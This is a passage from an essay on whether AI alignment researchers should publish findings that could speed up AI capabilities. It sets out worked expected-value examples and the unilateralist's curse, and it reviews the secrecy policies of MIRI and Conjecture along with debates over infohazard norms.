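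For C, the most useful evidence is what new abilities cost. Random Developer asked whether the missing abilities are like pretraining, where each improvement costs ten times as much as the last, or like reasoning, where a university group might add significant abilities to an existing model for under $5,000. If small groups keep making large gains this cheaply, the researcher should raise her 40% estimate. If new methods only help in enormous training runs, as the transformer's growing advantage at scale suggests, she should worry less about an idea that makes advanced AI cheap enough for everyone. Such an idea could still help the largest companies build advanced AI sooner.

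Evidence about D should affect what a researcher works on more than what she publishes. In 2018, MIRI expected an AGI built on principles similar to those of existing systems to be too opaque to align in practice. If developers learned to predict a new model's goals from its training, and those predictions held up when the model had a reason to hide its goals, the case for a new theory of alignment would be much weaker. But this would not change her estimate that a theory might speed up AI.

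## How can one decide without knowing the pathway?

A researcher who doesn't know which pathway is right can estimate what publication would be worth on each, then weight the two estimates by how likely she thinks each pathway is. Good estimates are hard to get, but she can use even rough ones to see which guesses the decision depends on.

### A worked example

On either pathway, publishing is worth its safety benefit minus the harm from acceleration. That harm is the expected number of days by which publishing brings advanced AI forward, multiplied by the harm of losing one day. If s is the probability that scaling is enough, B the benefit, d the days and h the harm per day, the value of publishing is

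s × (B − h·d under scaling) + (1 − s) × (B − h·d under insight).

The researcher with the theory of goals can serve as an example, with invented numbers. She measures benefit in months of work by one good safety team. She puts the harm of losing a day at 0.3 months, the same as if nine such teams each lost a day's work. As explained earlier, an abstract theory is both more useful for safety and more dangerous to publish if advanced AI needs a new idea.

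| | Scaling | Insight |
|---|---|---|
| Safety benefit | 2 | 20 |
| Expected days of acceleration | 1 | 100 |
| Harm at 0.3 per day | 0.3 | 30 |
| Value of publishing | +1.7 | −10 |

If she gives scaling an 80% probability, publishing has an expected value of 0.80 × 1.7 + 0.20 × (−10) = −0.64. Staying silent has a value of zero, so she should stay silent. The two options have equal value when she gives scaling a probability of about 85%.

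She therefore withholds a theory even though she thinks publishing it would probably do good. She considers the insight pathway only a quarter as likely as scaling, but nearly six times as much is at stake on it, so the expected harm of publishing outweighs the expected benefit. If she considered only the likelier pathway, she would publish, which would be a mistake by her own estimates.

She could do better than silence by sharing the theory with only a few safety researchers. Suppose this preserves half the benefit and causes a tenth of the acceleration. Its value is then +0.97 under scaling and +7 under insight, or about +2.2 overall. Full publication would be better only if she thought scaling was more than 96% likely.

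*The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research* quotes a related estimate that Paul Christiano made for the whole field, and adapts it to single papers. Christiano guessed that 1% to 10% of AI researchers work on existential safety, and that they speed up capabilities about a tenth as much as they would by working on capabilities directly. He also guessed that a month of faster capabilities does ten times as much harm as a month of safety progress does good. Multiplying the three figures gives a harm equal to 1% to 10% of the benefit. Because this is an average over many projects, it's reassuring about the typical paper but not much help with a rare theory whose effects might be far larger.

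### How far the answer moves

The result for full publication is fragile. The table below changes one input at a time.

| Change to the example | Full publication | Selective release |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.64 | +2.18 |
| Scaling is 60% likely | −2.98 | +3.38 |
| Scaling is 90% likely | +0.53 | +1.57 |
| Harm is 0.2 per day | +1.44 | +2.38 |
| Harm is 0.5 per day | −4.80 | +1.76 |
| 50 days of acceleration under insight | +2.36 | +2.48 |
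| 300 days of acceleration under insight | −12.64 | +0.98 |

Lowering the harm per day from 0.3 to 0.26 would make publication worthwhile. Nobody can estimate that figure to within a factor of two, so this researcher can't use the example to decide whether to publish in full. But it does show that the choice is close and that she should seriously consider selective release.

She should question the 100-day estimate most. If others would take ten years to find the missing idea, an average acceleration of 100 days implies a 2.7% chance that her theory contains it. Publication breaks even at about 2.4%, or one in 41. If the chance is instead one in 1,000, the expected acceleration under the insight pathway is less than four days. Full publication is then worth about +5 and beats selective release, because there is little acceleration to avoid. Most theorists should probably use a figure closer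 to one in 1,000, since so many of them are looking for the same idea.

In practice, this method doesn't justify secrecy about everything, even though a small chance of an enormous harm can outweigh every ordinary benefit. If a researcher assigns a 99% probability to scaling, she should withhold her work only if she expects publication to speed up advanced AI by more than about 628 days in the case where insight is the pathway. If the necessary idea would otherwise take ten years to find, she would have to believe her theory had a 17% chance of containing it, which very few people could defend.

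The harm per day may also differ between the pathways. If advanced AI needs a new idea, publishing that idea shortens the period before anyone has the new method. Those days may be worth less than later ones because safety researchers can't yet experiment on the method, and at 0.2 per day the loss under insight disappears. But if Byrnes is right that superintelligence would follow the first clearly relevant results within about two years, the early days will be most of the time anyone gets.

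Selective release looks good in every row, but only because of two invented fractions. One of them, the assumption that selective release causes a tenth of the acceleration, has to allow for leaks. Suppose a leak causes all the acceleration and a kept secret causes none. If each recipient has an independent 2% chance of leaking the theory, the chance of a leak is 10% with five recipients and 45% with thirty, at which point selective release is no better than silence.

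Sharing with only a small circle also makes it harder to keep half the benefit. *Consider keeping your threat models private* points out that if accounts of new ways AI could cause harm were moved off the public internet, researchers outside the major organisations would lose access to them. Public forums also gather information from many people, including some the researcher has never heard of. If the person who could have used her theory isn't among the five she picked, the benefit may be much less than half.

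### Where the inputs come from

The earlier ratings of different types of result are a starting point, but they describe typical cases. For a particular paper, the most useful checklist is in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020), which assesses whether publishing research that could be misused helps attackers more than defenders. It leaves out the wider benefits of science, such as economic growth, so the result is only one consideration in deciding whether to publish.

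Publication helps attackers less if they would have got the knowledge anyway, which Shevlane and Dafoe call counterfactual possession. An attacker might discover it independently or learn it from another attacker. Publication also helps attackers only if they come across the paper, understand it and can put it into practice, which may take a lot of money or other knowledge. The people who gain most are therefore in a "Goldilocks zone", capable enough to apply the result but not to discover it.

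Code and trained models mostly help people with less skill or money, while a deep scientific insight can help even the best experts. Shevlane and Dafoe describe an extreme "Einstein case", in which only a handful of scientists could have produced the knowledge, so nearly every expert could benefit from it.

On the insight pathway, the theory of goals may be an Einstein case, an idea that few people could have had. Many people can copy a published result even when few could have come up with it. This weakens the common argument that withholding AI research is pointless because others can reproduce it. The two master's students who replicated GPT-2, for example, already knew that the model existed and roughly how it worked.

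On the defenders' side, Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether a good defence exists and how hard it is to spread. A software company can often fix a flaw within weeks and send the repair to every user automatically. By contrast, when a method for working out a building's master key from an ordinary one was published in 2003, its discoverer knew of no simple and fully effective defence except giving up master keys, which meant changing locks by hand all over the world. Sometimes no defence exists. A blueprint for a uranium centrifuge, for example, helps someone build a bomb but doesn't help anyone build a better shelter.

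Shevlane and Dafoe built the framework to assess deliberate misuse, and they set aside structural risks such as military instability. In an appendix, they suggest extending it to unintended harms by replacing attackers with users who are careless or put other goals ahead of safety. Acceleration is a similar case, in which the people to worry about are AI developers. The framework's questions about independent discovery and the ability to use a result apply well here, and their answers mostly determine the days of acceleration. Leading developers can use almost any result, so for them the answer depends on how soon they would have found it on their own.

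The question about defence needs more adapting. The nearest equivalent to a patch is safety work that the same publication makes possible, such as using the theory of goals to catch a system with the wrong goal. If scaling is enough, that work has to reach only a few large developers. If a new idea lets thousands of groups build advanced AI, it has to reach all of them, because one careless group could cause a disaster. Shevlane and Dafoe also point out that when harms are unintended, researchers can try to fix the technology itself before publishing. The theorist could therefore hold back a method for building goal-directed systems until she has a working test for bad goals to release with it.

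They also argue, though this is harder to accept, that a researcher shouldn't justify publishing a result by saying that another group will soon publish it. She should instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" If ten groups have the same dangerous result, each can truthfully say that another will probably publish it, so all ten publish.

This is good advice about groups that might follow the same policy. It makes less sense for a company that will publish regardless of what safety researchers do, because ignoring that company would make withholding look more effective than it is. The theorist should leave other safety groups out of her estimate of independent discovery but include the company.

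Independent discovery affects the benefit of publishing as well as the harm. If a university laboratory would publish the same theory in a month, publishing now gives it to safety researchers only a month earlier. But if a company would find it in a month and keep it secret, safety researchers might not see it for years. Publishing then helps them a lot and that company only a little, although it could still help the company's rivals. So when companies keep their capabilities research secret, that is sometimes a reason for safety researchers to publish more.

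### Secrecy and the lone discoverer

In *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes*, Beren Millidge (2023) doubts two assumptions that researchers tend to make when they keep ideas secret: that the ideas are new and that they work. He initially favoured secrecy but changed his mind after seeing how it worked in the alignment community. Several times, people told him they had an extremely dangerous idea that turned out, when he finally heard it, to have been in the machine-learning literature for years, with mixed evidence that it helped.

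He has a good explanation of why this keeps happening. Somebody who thinks an idea is too dangerous to pursue has little reason to spend days checking whether it's new, and even less to run experiments on it. An apparent gap in the literature is also weak evidence of novelty, because researchers can rarely publish a failure and several doctoral students may have already tried the idea and moved on.

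Claiming to have a dangerous idea also brings status, because it makes the person seem brilliant and responsible. Nobody can check the claim, so people can exaggerate without consequence. Millidge compares this to a market in which investors can't bet against an overpriced share.

More broadly, he objects that secrecy rests on a "great man" view of science, in which one genius solves the problem. He thinks alignment will need many people building on each other's work, as other sciences have. He doesn't think sharing with trusted insiders solves this, because they will be overloaded and most of the important ideas will come from outside the group. Einstein did some of his best work as a patent clerk, and he couldn't have done it if a few elite universities had kept physics to themselves.

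One idea can still matter enormously even if thousands of people have to apply it, and the history of the transformer supports this. But any particular researcher is very unlikely to have such an idea. Millidge is therefore more persuasive about the 2.7% in the example than about the ten years.

He would allow secrecy only when there is strong evidence that an idea meets four conditions. The idea must advance capabilities more than a typical paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. It must also work on real systems at scale, be unknown in the field, and have no safety use. He accepts that people generally shouldn't share, for example, a technique that makes training 100 times faster.

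These conditions fit the scaling pathway well but not the insight pathway, where nobody could show in advance that one part of an unfinished algorithm works at scale. The fourth condition would also rule out secrecy for any theory with the slightest safety use, however much it sped up AI. Weighing the benefit against the harm, as in the expected-value model, seems better than treating any safety use as decisive. But the third condition requires only a literature search, and everyone should apply it before considering the others.

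### The value of waiting

A researcher who waits can usually still publish later, but she can't undo publication, so she has some reason to wait if she expects to learn something useful. In the example, suppose she could find out for certain which pathway is right before deciding. She would publish only under scaling, so waiting would have an expected value of 0.80 × 1.7, or +1.36, compared with −0.64 for publishing now. Even if the delay halved the safety benefit, waiting would be worth +0.56.

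She won't find out for certain. In an earlier example, we assumed that another year of steady AI progress was 95% likely if scaling is enough and 80% likely if it isn't. On those figures, one such year would raise her confidence that scaling is enough from 80% to 83%, two would raise it to just under 85%, and three to 87%. She would therefore need three years to clearly pass the break-even point, and if scaling really is enough, that could be too late for the theory to help.

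She can learn about her own theory much faster than she can settle the pathway question. A literature search takes days, and a capable critic could find a fatal error in a week. Either check could reduce the 100 days to almost nothing. Waiting a few weeks for them does little harm, but delaying indefinitely in the hope of settling the pathway question probably isn't worth it.

Even when the checks go well, waiting to publish leaves others less time to build on the theory. The author also misses corrections from readers she wouldn't have thought to ask, and may build a second theory on a mistake in the first.

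In *“Endgame safety” for AGI*, Byrnes argues for waiting. He declines to discuss some of his opinions about how AGI will work, even with other safety researchers, because he thinks each is either wrong or dangerous to spread. If one of these opinions is right, somebody will eventually publish it, and safety researchers can then start the work that depends on it. Until then, he thinks they should work on something else.

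People more often cite independent discovery as a reason to publish, since it limits what secrecy can achieve, but Byrnes is right that it also reduces the harm secrecy does. His argument is strongest when safety researchers have other useful work to do and the work that depends on the withheld idea won't take long. But it is hard to reconcile with his belief that superintelligence could follow the first relevant results within months. Unless somebody publishes the idea well before anyone gets it to work, safety researchers who wait for it may have almost no time to use it.

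People can also worry too much about irreversibility. A commenter on *The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research* pointed out that almost any internet comment has irreversible consequences. Someone arguing for secrecy therefore has to show that the consequences are likely to be large. Even asking a senior researcher to check each post would lead many people to write fewer. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda criticised the *Security Mindset* post because he thought that newcomers worried far too much about publishing and that this anxiety drove some of them out of the field.

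The post's author later agreed with him and admitted being too new at the time to judge which research was dangerous. Another commenter, who worries a lot about safety research speeding up AI, also agreed about beginners. That commenter was more concerned about people who have worked in the field for years and made progress on the general problem of building AGI. A researcher's record is therefore a useful guide to how long she should hesitate before publishing.

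### The unilateralist's curse

When several people can each release the same result, the most optimistic of them decides whether it is released. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. Suppose five people hold a result that would do harm if released. Each wants to do good, but has a 20% chance of wrongly judging release to be safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five judge correctly is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the chance that at least one of them releases it is about 67%.

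In general, the chance that at least one person errs is 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is each person's chance of error and N is the number of people. With ten people in the example, it rises to 89%. This can happen even if nobody is selfish or biased. The average judgement of a large group may be accurate, but the highest judgement gets further from the truth as the group grows, and the highest one determines what happens.

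Bostrom and colleagues give the hydrogen bomb as an example. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each had decided to keep that secret. Then the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced the mechanism together and published it, because they thought nuclear secrecy was making the Cold War worse. The paper leaves open whether this did more harm than good.

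In practice, errors are seldom independent. Alignment researchers read the same forums and often make the same mistakes. If all five people in the example always erred together, the chance of release would be only 20%. The theorist may also be the only person with her theory. In that case, the curse applies only once she shares it, because each recipient could also decide to release it.

One way to reduce the curse is for everyone to discuss the evidence first, though this can be awkward when the idea is dangerous, since explaining it spreads it. Another is for each person to demand stronger evidence as the group grows. In one of the paper's models, a person acting alone should go ahead whenever her estimate of the value is above zero. With four people, each should wait for an estimate at least one standard deviation above zero.

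People can also defer to the group even when they disagree with it, which Bostrom and colleagues call "comply in action, defy in thought". A majority vote works well. If five people each err independently 20% of the time, the majority is wrong only 6% of the time. If a vote is impossible, each person can imagine how one would go and act on the expected result. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would remove the bias towards release, though few people would accept it.

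*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* points out that the curse depends on people naively following their own judgement. Suppose the five start out thinking that release is equally likely to be good or bad, and each person's judgement is right 80% of the time. One of them favours release. Her decision matters only if none of the other four releases the result. If each of them would release it if they thought it safe, all four must have judged it harmful. Given that, the chance that she is right falls from 80% to about 1.5%, so she should not release it.

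But if everyone reasons this way, everyone keeps quiet, and no one can tell from the others' silence what they think. To avoid this, each person who favours release can release only some of the time. In the post's example, fifteen people have judgements that are right 75% of the time, and each one who favours release should go ahead with a probability of about 15%. The chance that they release a harmful result is then 43%, compared with 99% if each person simply acts on their own judgement. If they could share their judgements and take a majority vote, they would get it wrong less than 2% of the time.

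*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history doesn't support conformity, which Bostrom and colleagues concede. Much progress came from dissidents who ignored their peers. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, though most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They also think past societies discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse may have been a useful correction.

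A researcher therefore needs to know whether her own community is biased toward publishing or withholding. Academics get credit for publishing first, so the curse probably worsens their existing bias toward publishing. A safety group that rewards secrecy, as Millidge describes, may be biased toward withholding, and telling its members to defer to their colleagues could leave good work unpublished.

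### Respecting other people's risk models

Selective release works only if all recipients keep the information secret, even those who think secrecy is unnecessary. In the forum post *Don’t Share Information Exfohazardous on Others’ AI-Risk Models*, Ruthenis proposes that if a researcher tells someone something she considers dangerous to spread, that person should not spread it, even if they think she's wrong.

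Alignment researchers disagree about where the danger lies, and nobody knows who is right. The argument is that if they feel free to share whatever seems harmless to them, either dangerous information will get out through someone who doesn't believe in the danger, or researchers will stop talking to anyone who disagrees with them.

One commenter called this a terrible policy. Suppose Alice explains her research to a colleague and Bob thinks it's dangerous. If the colleague must then keep quiet, Bob has a veto over work that has nothing to do with him, and some people think nearly everything is dangerous. If 20 researchers each had such a veto and independently objected to 5% of harmless results, together they would block 64% of those results. This is the unilateralist's curse in reverse, in which the most pessimistic person decides for everyone.

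Ruthenis replied that the rule protects only the person who shared the information, so Alice can ask her colleague to keep quiet about her work, but Bob can't. The rule also exempts anything the recipient already knew or later discovers independently. The commenter accepted this and restated the rule with a time limit, under which the recipient must not tell anyone until the date they would have learned the information without being told.

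The narrow rule still holds despite the objection. It is little more than ordinary confidentiality, applied where people are tempted to make an exception because they think the facts support them. It makes it safer for the theorist to ask her critics for their opinion, but it doesn't settle whether she should publish her own work or give them the power to stop her.

The time limit is the weak part because nobody knows how long they would have taken to discover an idea they have already heard, and someone who wants to publish will guess a short time. Ruthenis also admits that hearing an idea can nudge a researcher towards rediscovering it, and she may then sincerely believe she found it alone. People can reduce both problems by agreeing on the terms, including a date to reconsider, before anyone explains the idea.

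### Questions to answer before release

A researcher can go through these questions in order and stop as soon as one settles the matter.

1. Has anyone already published this result, or tried it and found that it doesn't work?
2. What would safety researchers do with it on each pathway, and how much would they lose if it came out a year later?
3. Who could use it to build more capable AI, and how long would they take to find it without help?
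4. How confident in scaling would I have to be for full publication to break even, and am I clearly above or below that?
5. Could a few named people get most of the safety benefit from it, and have they agreed to keep it private?
6. What do several capable people with different views of AI risk think, and would a majority of them release it?
7. If I wait, what do I expect to learn, and on what date will I decide again?

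## How have independent safety groups handled publication?

In November 2018, MIRI made its research "nondisclosed-by-default", whereas academics generally publish by default. Results would stay inside the organisation unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

### MIRI's reasons and what it expected to lose

MIRI feared that a theory of alignment might be as useful to AI developers as probability theory is. Nate Soares also gave reasons not to publish that would hold even if none of the work proved dangerous.

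The most interesting reason for MIRI's new policy was that worrying about publication made researchers think less freely. An idea about alignment might also help people build more capable AI, and it took a lot of effort to work out whether it would, so researchers tended to avoid such ideas altogether. Soares thought these might include most of the deep insights MIRI was looking for. At closed retreats, where everyone understood that discussions would stay private, researchers reported thinking more freely and brainstorming more widely. Under the new policy, they could tell colleagues about an idea first and ask whether it was dangerous only when somebody wanted to publish it.

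This evidence is weak because people often think well on retreats. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) noted that small retreats seemed to produce unusually good conversations, and attributed much of this to the retreats being new and short. Secrecy may have contributed less than the researchers believed.

Soares also thought researchers would concentrate better if they stopped wondering how their work looked to outsiders. Start-up founders give the same reason for working in secret, though Soares didn't consider this a major benefit by itself. Finally, he thought outsiders would lose little. People who had read MIRI's papers often badly misunderstood why it did the research, so he doubted that sharing even rougher ideas would help them.

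Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to attract and evaluate new researchers, since it would have fewer chances to try working with candidates. It would get less feedback from visitors and outside researchers, and donors would find it harder to tell whether its work deserved support. Other researchers would miss insights that might have sped up their work, and keeping secrets would take time and strain relationships. MIRI planned to work hard on the hiring problem and expected to bear the full effect of most of the other drawbacks. Even so, Soares predicted that the policy would significantly speed up MIRI's research overall.

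### What became of the research

In December 2019, MIRI reported steady progress but was disappointed with its concrete results. A year later, Soares wrote that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". It sought new foundations for AI that would make systems easier to align than those trained by today's methods. He and MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in the project to keep it as their main focus, partly because it was moving too slowly.

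Soares didn't know whether MIRI had executed the project badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. He didn't mention secrecy, although it could have contributed to any poor execution.

The project's failure is only weak evidence against secrecy, even though Soares had predicted that secrecy would speed up research, because ambitious research usually fails whether or not anyone publishes it. Suppose a project like this has a 10% chance of success in the open, and that secrecy either makes no difference or halves that chance. Someone who starts out thinking these equally likely should, after the failure, be only 51% confident that secrecy was harmful. Measuring secrecy's effect would require comparing many open and secret projects of similar difficulty, which nobody has done. MIRI's other research doesn't provide a comparison, since most of it was private too. MIRI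 did publish some, including Cartesian frames, a new way to describe agents and their surroundings, but warned that its public work wasn't representative.

We also can't learn much from the failure about whether secrecy prevented any harm. If the new foundations never worked, AI developers probably couldn't have done much with them. MIRI couldn't have known in 2018 that the work would fail.

MIRI's experience during the pandemic is a better reason to suspect that secrecy slowed it down. Many of its researchers lived and worked together in rural areas, and MIRI credited this with shorter feedback cycles and more changes of direction. The biggest change was to move away from the 2017 project. If more discussion among colleagues helped the researchers see that the project wasn't working, outside critics might have helped them see it sooner. But outsiders might also have misunderstood the project,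 as Soares said they had misunderstood MIRI's earlier papers.

There is little sign of the predicted funding problem in MIRI's 2020 figures. MIRI received about $6.4 million and spent slightly more than $7.4 million, partly because of the pandemic, but felt secure enough not to hold a winter fundraiser. More than two thirds of the money it received came from one foundation, Open Philanthropy. A foundation that size can ask for a private briefing, which most small donors can't, so secrecy may have made MIRI more dependent on a few funders. Some people on the forums were uneasy about paying for research they couldn't see. One commenter pointed out that a group might publish nothing because it has produced nothing publishable, or because its members enjoy believing they have exciting secrets.

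A former MIRI researcher criticised a rule that staff shouldn't ask one another what they were working on. The rule was meant to hide who was working on a secret project, but that information would hardly help anyone build AI. The former researcher thought staff should be free to say they had a secret project without saying which one, and suspected that the rule's real effect was to isolate people and make them easier to control. Another commenter replied that people with security clearances routinely work under much stricter rules. Someone else had the impression that many researchers preferred to say nothing to avoid working out what they were allowed to say, but the former researcher answered that the rule was compulsory.

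The former researcher has a good point about the rule, since a ban on questions prevents a lot of useful conversation between colleagues and protects very little. The claim about control is harder to assess, because an overcautious group might adopt the same rule without wanting to control anyone.

By early 2024, MIRI had put policy and public communication ahead of research. It thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time to prevent human extinction, and hoped governments would agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. It planned to keep doing some research and to expand its research team, partly to communicate results better. This strategy depended on openness, since MIRI had to explain what it believed to persuade governments. In 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

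### Conjecture's procedure

Conjecture, an alignment start-up, published its internal policy on information hazards in 2022. The policy covers only information that could speed up the arrival of AGI, and it sorts projects into three levels.

| Level | Who may know | Who must agree before it becomes more open |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | People named on a written list | Every project member and the company's coordinator |
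| Private | Groups named in the project's records, such as another alignment organisation | Every project member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
| Public | Anyone | |

When a project starts, its leader meets an appointed coordinator, initially the company's head, Connor Leahy. They discuss what information the project covers, where it is already written down, who knows about it and who ought to know. They then choose a secrecy level. Anyone can ask for a project to start as secret, and the coordinator must justify a refusal. Any new technical or conceptual project that "could conceivably lead to capabilities progress" should start as secret.

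A secret or private project has an access document. For a secret project, the document lists everyone who knows the secret and any details that members may discuss more widely. To add someone, a member asks the project leader and then gives the whole team a chance to object. If anyone objects, the coordinator decides. If nobody objects, the coordinator can still veto the new person, but should do so only because of private information.

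Conjecture divides information this finely to limit leaks. If each of 30 employees has a 95% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all of them do is 21%. At 99% each, it is 74%. The company dismisses anyone, including its leaders, who deliberately leaks a secret, but treats mistakes more leniently so that people report them.

Conjecture's staff may say that they are working on a secret project as long as they reveal nothing else, which is roughly what the former MIRI researcher wanted. Conjecture also recognised that secrecy can be lonely, especially for young employees who have moved abroad and socialise mainly with colleagues. It considered giving some projects a trusted person who would provide emotional support but know only the outline of the work, partly because stressed or isolated people are more likely to leak.

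A group can make a project secret much more easily than it can publish it, because its most pessimistic member can block publication before any outsider has a say. Conjecture thought a leak could be catastrophic, so it accepted that some harmless results would stay private. Conjecture's policy was also meant to stop secrets from conferring status, and a junior engineer might know things that a senior one didn't. A written rule probably can't prevent the status-seeking that Beren Millidge, who worked at Conjecture, later described.

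One reader objected that Conjecture had described a process without explaining how to decide whether, and why, to treat a particular idea as dangerous. The policy mostly leaves this decision to the project leader and the coordinator. Its examples of hazards all concern training neural networks faster: code, a technique or a specific theory for doing this, or news that Conjecture is using or even considering a published technique. These examples would help someone judge a new training method, but would be little help with a theory of how AI systems form goals.

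Conjecture's policy also gives conflicting advice about small risks. A new project should start as secret if it could conceivably improve capabilities, but an employee on a public project may openly discuss an experiment that is useful for alignment and unlikely to improve capabilities. Almost any alignment project could conceivably improve capabilities, so the first rule would make nearly everything secret. The second is more practical, but employees need some way to estimate the probability. Conjecture intended to write better guidelines after trying the policy for some months.

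### Could alignment researchers share one policy?

Two years earlier, Vanessa Kosoy (2020) had called in *Needed* for alignment researchers to develop publication guidelines together. Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of alignment, thought it unreasonable to expect every researcher to work out such difficult questions alone. She wanted criteria for deciding what to publish, people to ask for advice, and rules for handling dangerous results, including which experiments to run on them in secret. Organisations might already have private policies, but policies that each seem sensible can still work badly together. She later gave feedback on Conjecture's policy.

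Kosoy expected the right amount of secrecy to change over time. As long as no single group is likely to build safe AGI by itself, researchers depend on one another and should publish most results. Once a group might be able to build it alone, that group has more reason to keep its results secret.

One commenter doubted that anyone could write useful rules in advance, because new insights are by definition unexpected. They recommended talking to several senior colleagues instead. This would stop the least cautious person in an organisation from deciding alone, although the least cautious organisation could still publish.

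Another participant suggested starting from a list of what AI still lacks. A result is more dangerous if it supplies more of something on the list, is easy to put into practice, and would surprise the field. By this test, the theory of goals might be very surprising but hard to use. I think this is the most useful answer to the question Conjecture left open, although the participant recognised that the list itself could be dangerous. Researchers might have to keep it private, and then they couldn't debate it openly.

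A third suggestion was to treat alignment and capabilities as runners in a race, and to publish a result if it advances alignment more, relative to capabilities, than the rest of the world's research does. Someone replied that this test can mislead a group whose work usually does much better on it than average. If one of the group's results only just passes, publishing it still brings advanced AI closer and leaves less time for the group's better work.

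The sharpest disagreement was about who should write the policy. One commenter thought it unwise for alignment researchers to decide among themselves what to withhold, since the decision would affect the wider AI research community. The commenter argued that this community should take part, and that people tend to become defensive when outsiders impose rules on them. Kosoy answered that she wanted guidelines for her own research and for other alignment researchers who shared her concerns. She said the wider AI community didn't share those concerns, and she wanted to keep some results from that community.

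Kosoy is right about her own work, because a researcher doesn't need her readers' permission to leave something unpublished and can hardly ask them about a secret without revealing part of it. But a policy that covers only alignment researchers can't do much if advanced AI comes from scaling up existing methods, because other people will produce most of the advances. It could do much more if advanced AI needs a theoretical idea that an alignment researcher has.

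### Leake's case for near-total silence

In May 2024, Tamsin Leake argued in *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI* that nearly all ideas about AI should stay among trusted alignment researchers. She reasoned that aligned superintelligence is harder to build than just any superintelligence, and that far more people with far more money are trying to build the latter, so a new idea will usually help them more. Even a good alignment plan may be only a few changes away from a plan for a dangerous system.

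She rejected several common excuses for publishing. She argued that an idea that is already public can still do harm if another post draws attention to it. Attaching a warning doesn't make an idea safe either, since the warning shows readers that the idea is powerful. She also thought a harmful effect still counts when it is small. She admitted that no good system for private sharing existed, and advised people without one to keep their ideas to themselves or think about something else.

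In the comments, she took a milder position than the title suggests. She agreed that people should publish work that helps alignment more than capabilities, and said she mainly wanted them to stop publishing without considering the effects. She also thought that research on what goals to give an AI tended to be good, and included decision theory and some of Kosoy's mathematics in that category. She was much more worried about interpretability and other work on existing systems. In 2018, MIRI had worried most about theory, so she and MIRI would withhold quite different research.

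Several replies questioned whether leading laboratories pay attention to safety researchers' ideas. One commenter argued that capabilities researchers already have more ideas than they can test but don't know which are correct, and that they ignore most new ones unless somebody respected endorses them or experiments show they work. Another pointed out that testing ideas takes most of the effort in capabilities research, and that deep learning has produced many clever ideas that turned out to be useless.

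This argument is persuasive about untested suggestions on a forum, but less so about safety research that includes experiments. As we saw earlier, designers of new architectures used findings from interpretability, and companies adopted RLHF, which came with evidence that it worked. Leake's title groups "ideas", "insights" and "research" together, but tested research is much more likely than an untested idea to change what a laboratory does.

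Another commenter argued that if more than ten times as many people work on capabilities as on safety, and both groups are equally able, moving every safety researcher to capabilities would speed up that work by less than 10%. If not publishing halved the speed of safety research, the loss would be much larger. Someone objected that safety research can have an outsized effect on capabilities and gave RLHF as an example, but the commenter was sceptical of that example.

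The comparison works best if progress comes from many people making small contributions, as it mostly would on the scaling pathway. The number of people matters less if advanced AI depends on one missing idea, although any particular post is very unlikely to contain it.

Another objection was that people can't do their best thinking under "paranoid secrecy". Soares, however, had reported that secrecy helped MIRI's researchers think. Both could be right, because his researchers had colleagues to talk to, while someone working alone who followed Leake's advice would have nobody to correct her mistakes. She would also have no public work to show an employer. One commenter recommended small groups of researchers who trust each other, share work internally and release it in stages, which is how many alignment organisations already operate.

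Larger private networks are harder to protect. Another commenter proposed a forum that records who reads each post and alerts moderators when someone reads unusually many, but a reader could still share screenshots.

The strongest reply to Leake was that she hadn't shown existing alignment research to be nearly useless. If it is, researchers should stop doing it whether or not they publish. Otherwise, she needs evidence that publishing it helps capabilities more than alignment. The commenter thought very few capabilities advances, if any, had come accidentally from alignment work. That estimate seems too low given the history of RLHF and new architectures, but a few examples aren't enough to justify withholding almost everything.

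### Do the rules depend on the pathway?

The researcher with the theory of goals could ask each of these groups and people what to do. The table shows how much their answers would depend on which pathway she expects.

| Source of the rule | If scaling is probably enough | If a new idea is probably needed |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI (2018) | Keep it internal unless releasing it has a clear safety benefit | The same, with more reason for a long delay |
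| Conjecture | Start it as secret if it could conceivably improve capabilities | The same |
| Test suggested in reply to Kosoy | Less dangerous, because AI lacks little that a theory could supply | More dangerous if it supplies something on the list |
| Leake | Keep it private unless it helps alignment more than capabilities | The same |

The test suggested in reply to Kosoy is the only one that clearly gives a different answer on each pathway. Kosoy's own proposal depends on how close one group is to finishing safe AGI, and a group could be close on either pathway. Leake explicitly said that helping capabilities more than alignment would be harmful even if superintelligence were far away.

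MIRI considered the pathways more carefully than the others but kept the same default for both pathways, because Soares didn't want a policy that was safe only if AGI was close. By 2023, GPT-4 had made some MIRI staff think it more plausible that people could build AGI with few or no new algorithms. By Soares's 2018 reasoning, this should have made them less worried about publishing theory.

A fixed default is practical because colleagues who disagree about the pathway can all follow it, and nobody can get around it by choosing whichever forecast suits them. It also makes sense at the start of a project, when no one knows what the research will find. It is harder to justify once there is a finished result that readers could use. MIRI's policy at least let staff consider the pathway at that point, when they decided whether to release something. Conjecture left that decision to project members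 and outside advisers, any of whom might have a different pathway in mind.

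## How do AI companies decide what research to publish?

MIRI and Conjecture published the rules they used to decide what to keep private. AI companies rarely do this, so outsiders depend on short company statements and on current and former employees who talk to reporters. Both sources suggest that leading companies share less research than they did before ChatGPT, but employees and companies sometimes give different reasons for the change.

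### Before ChatGPT

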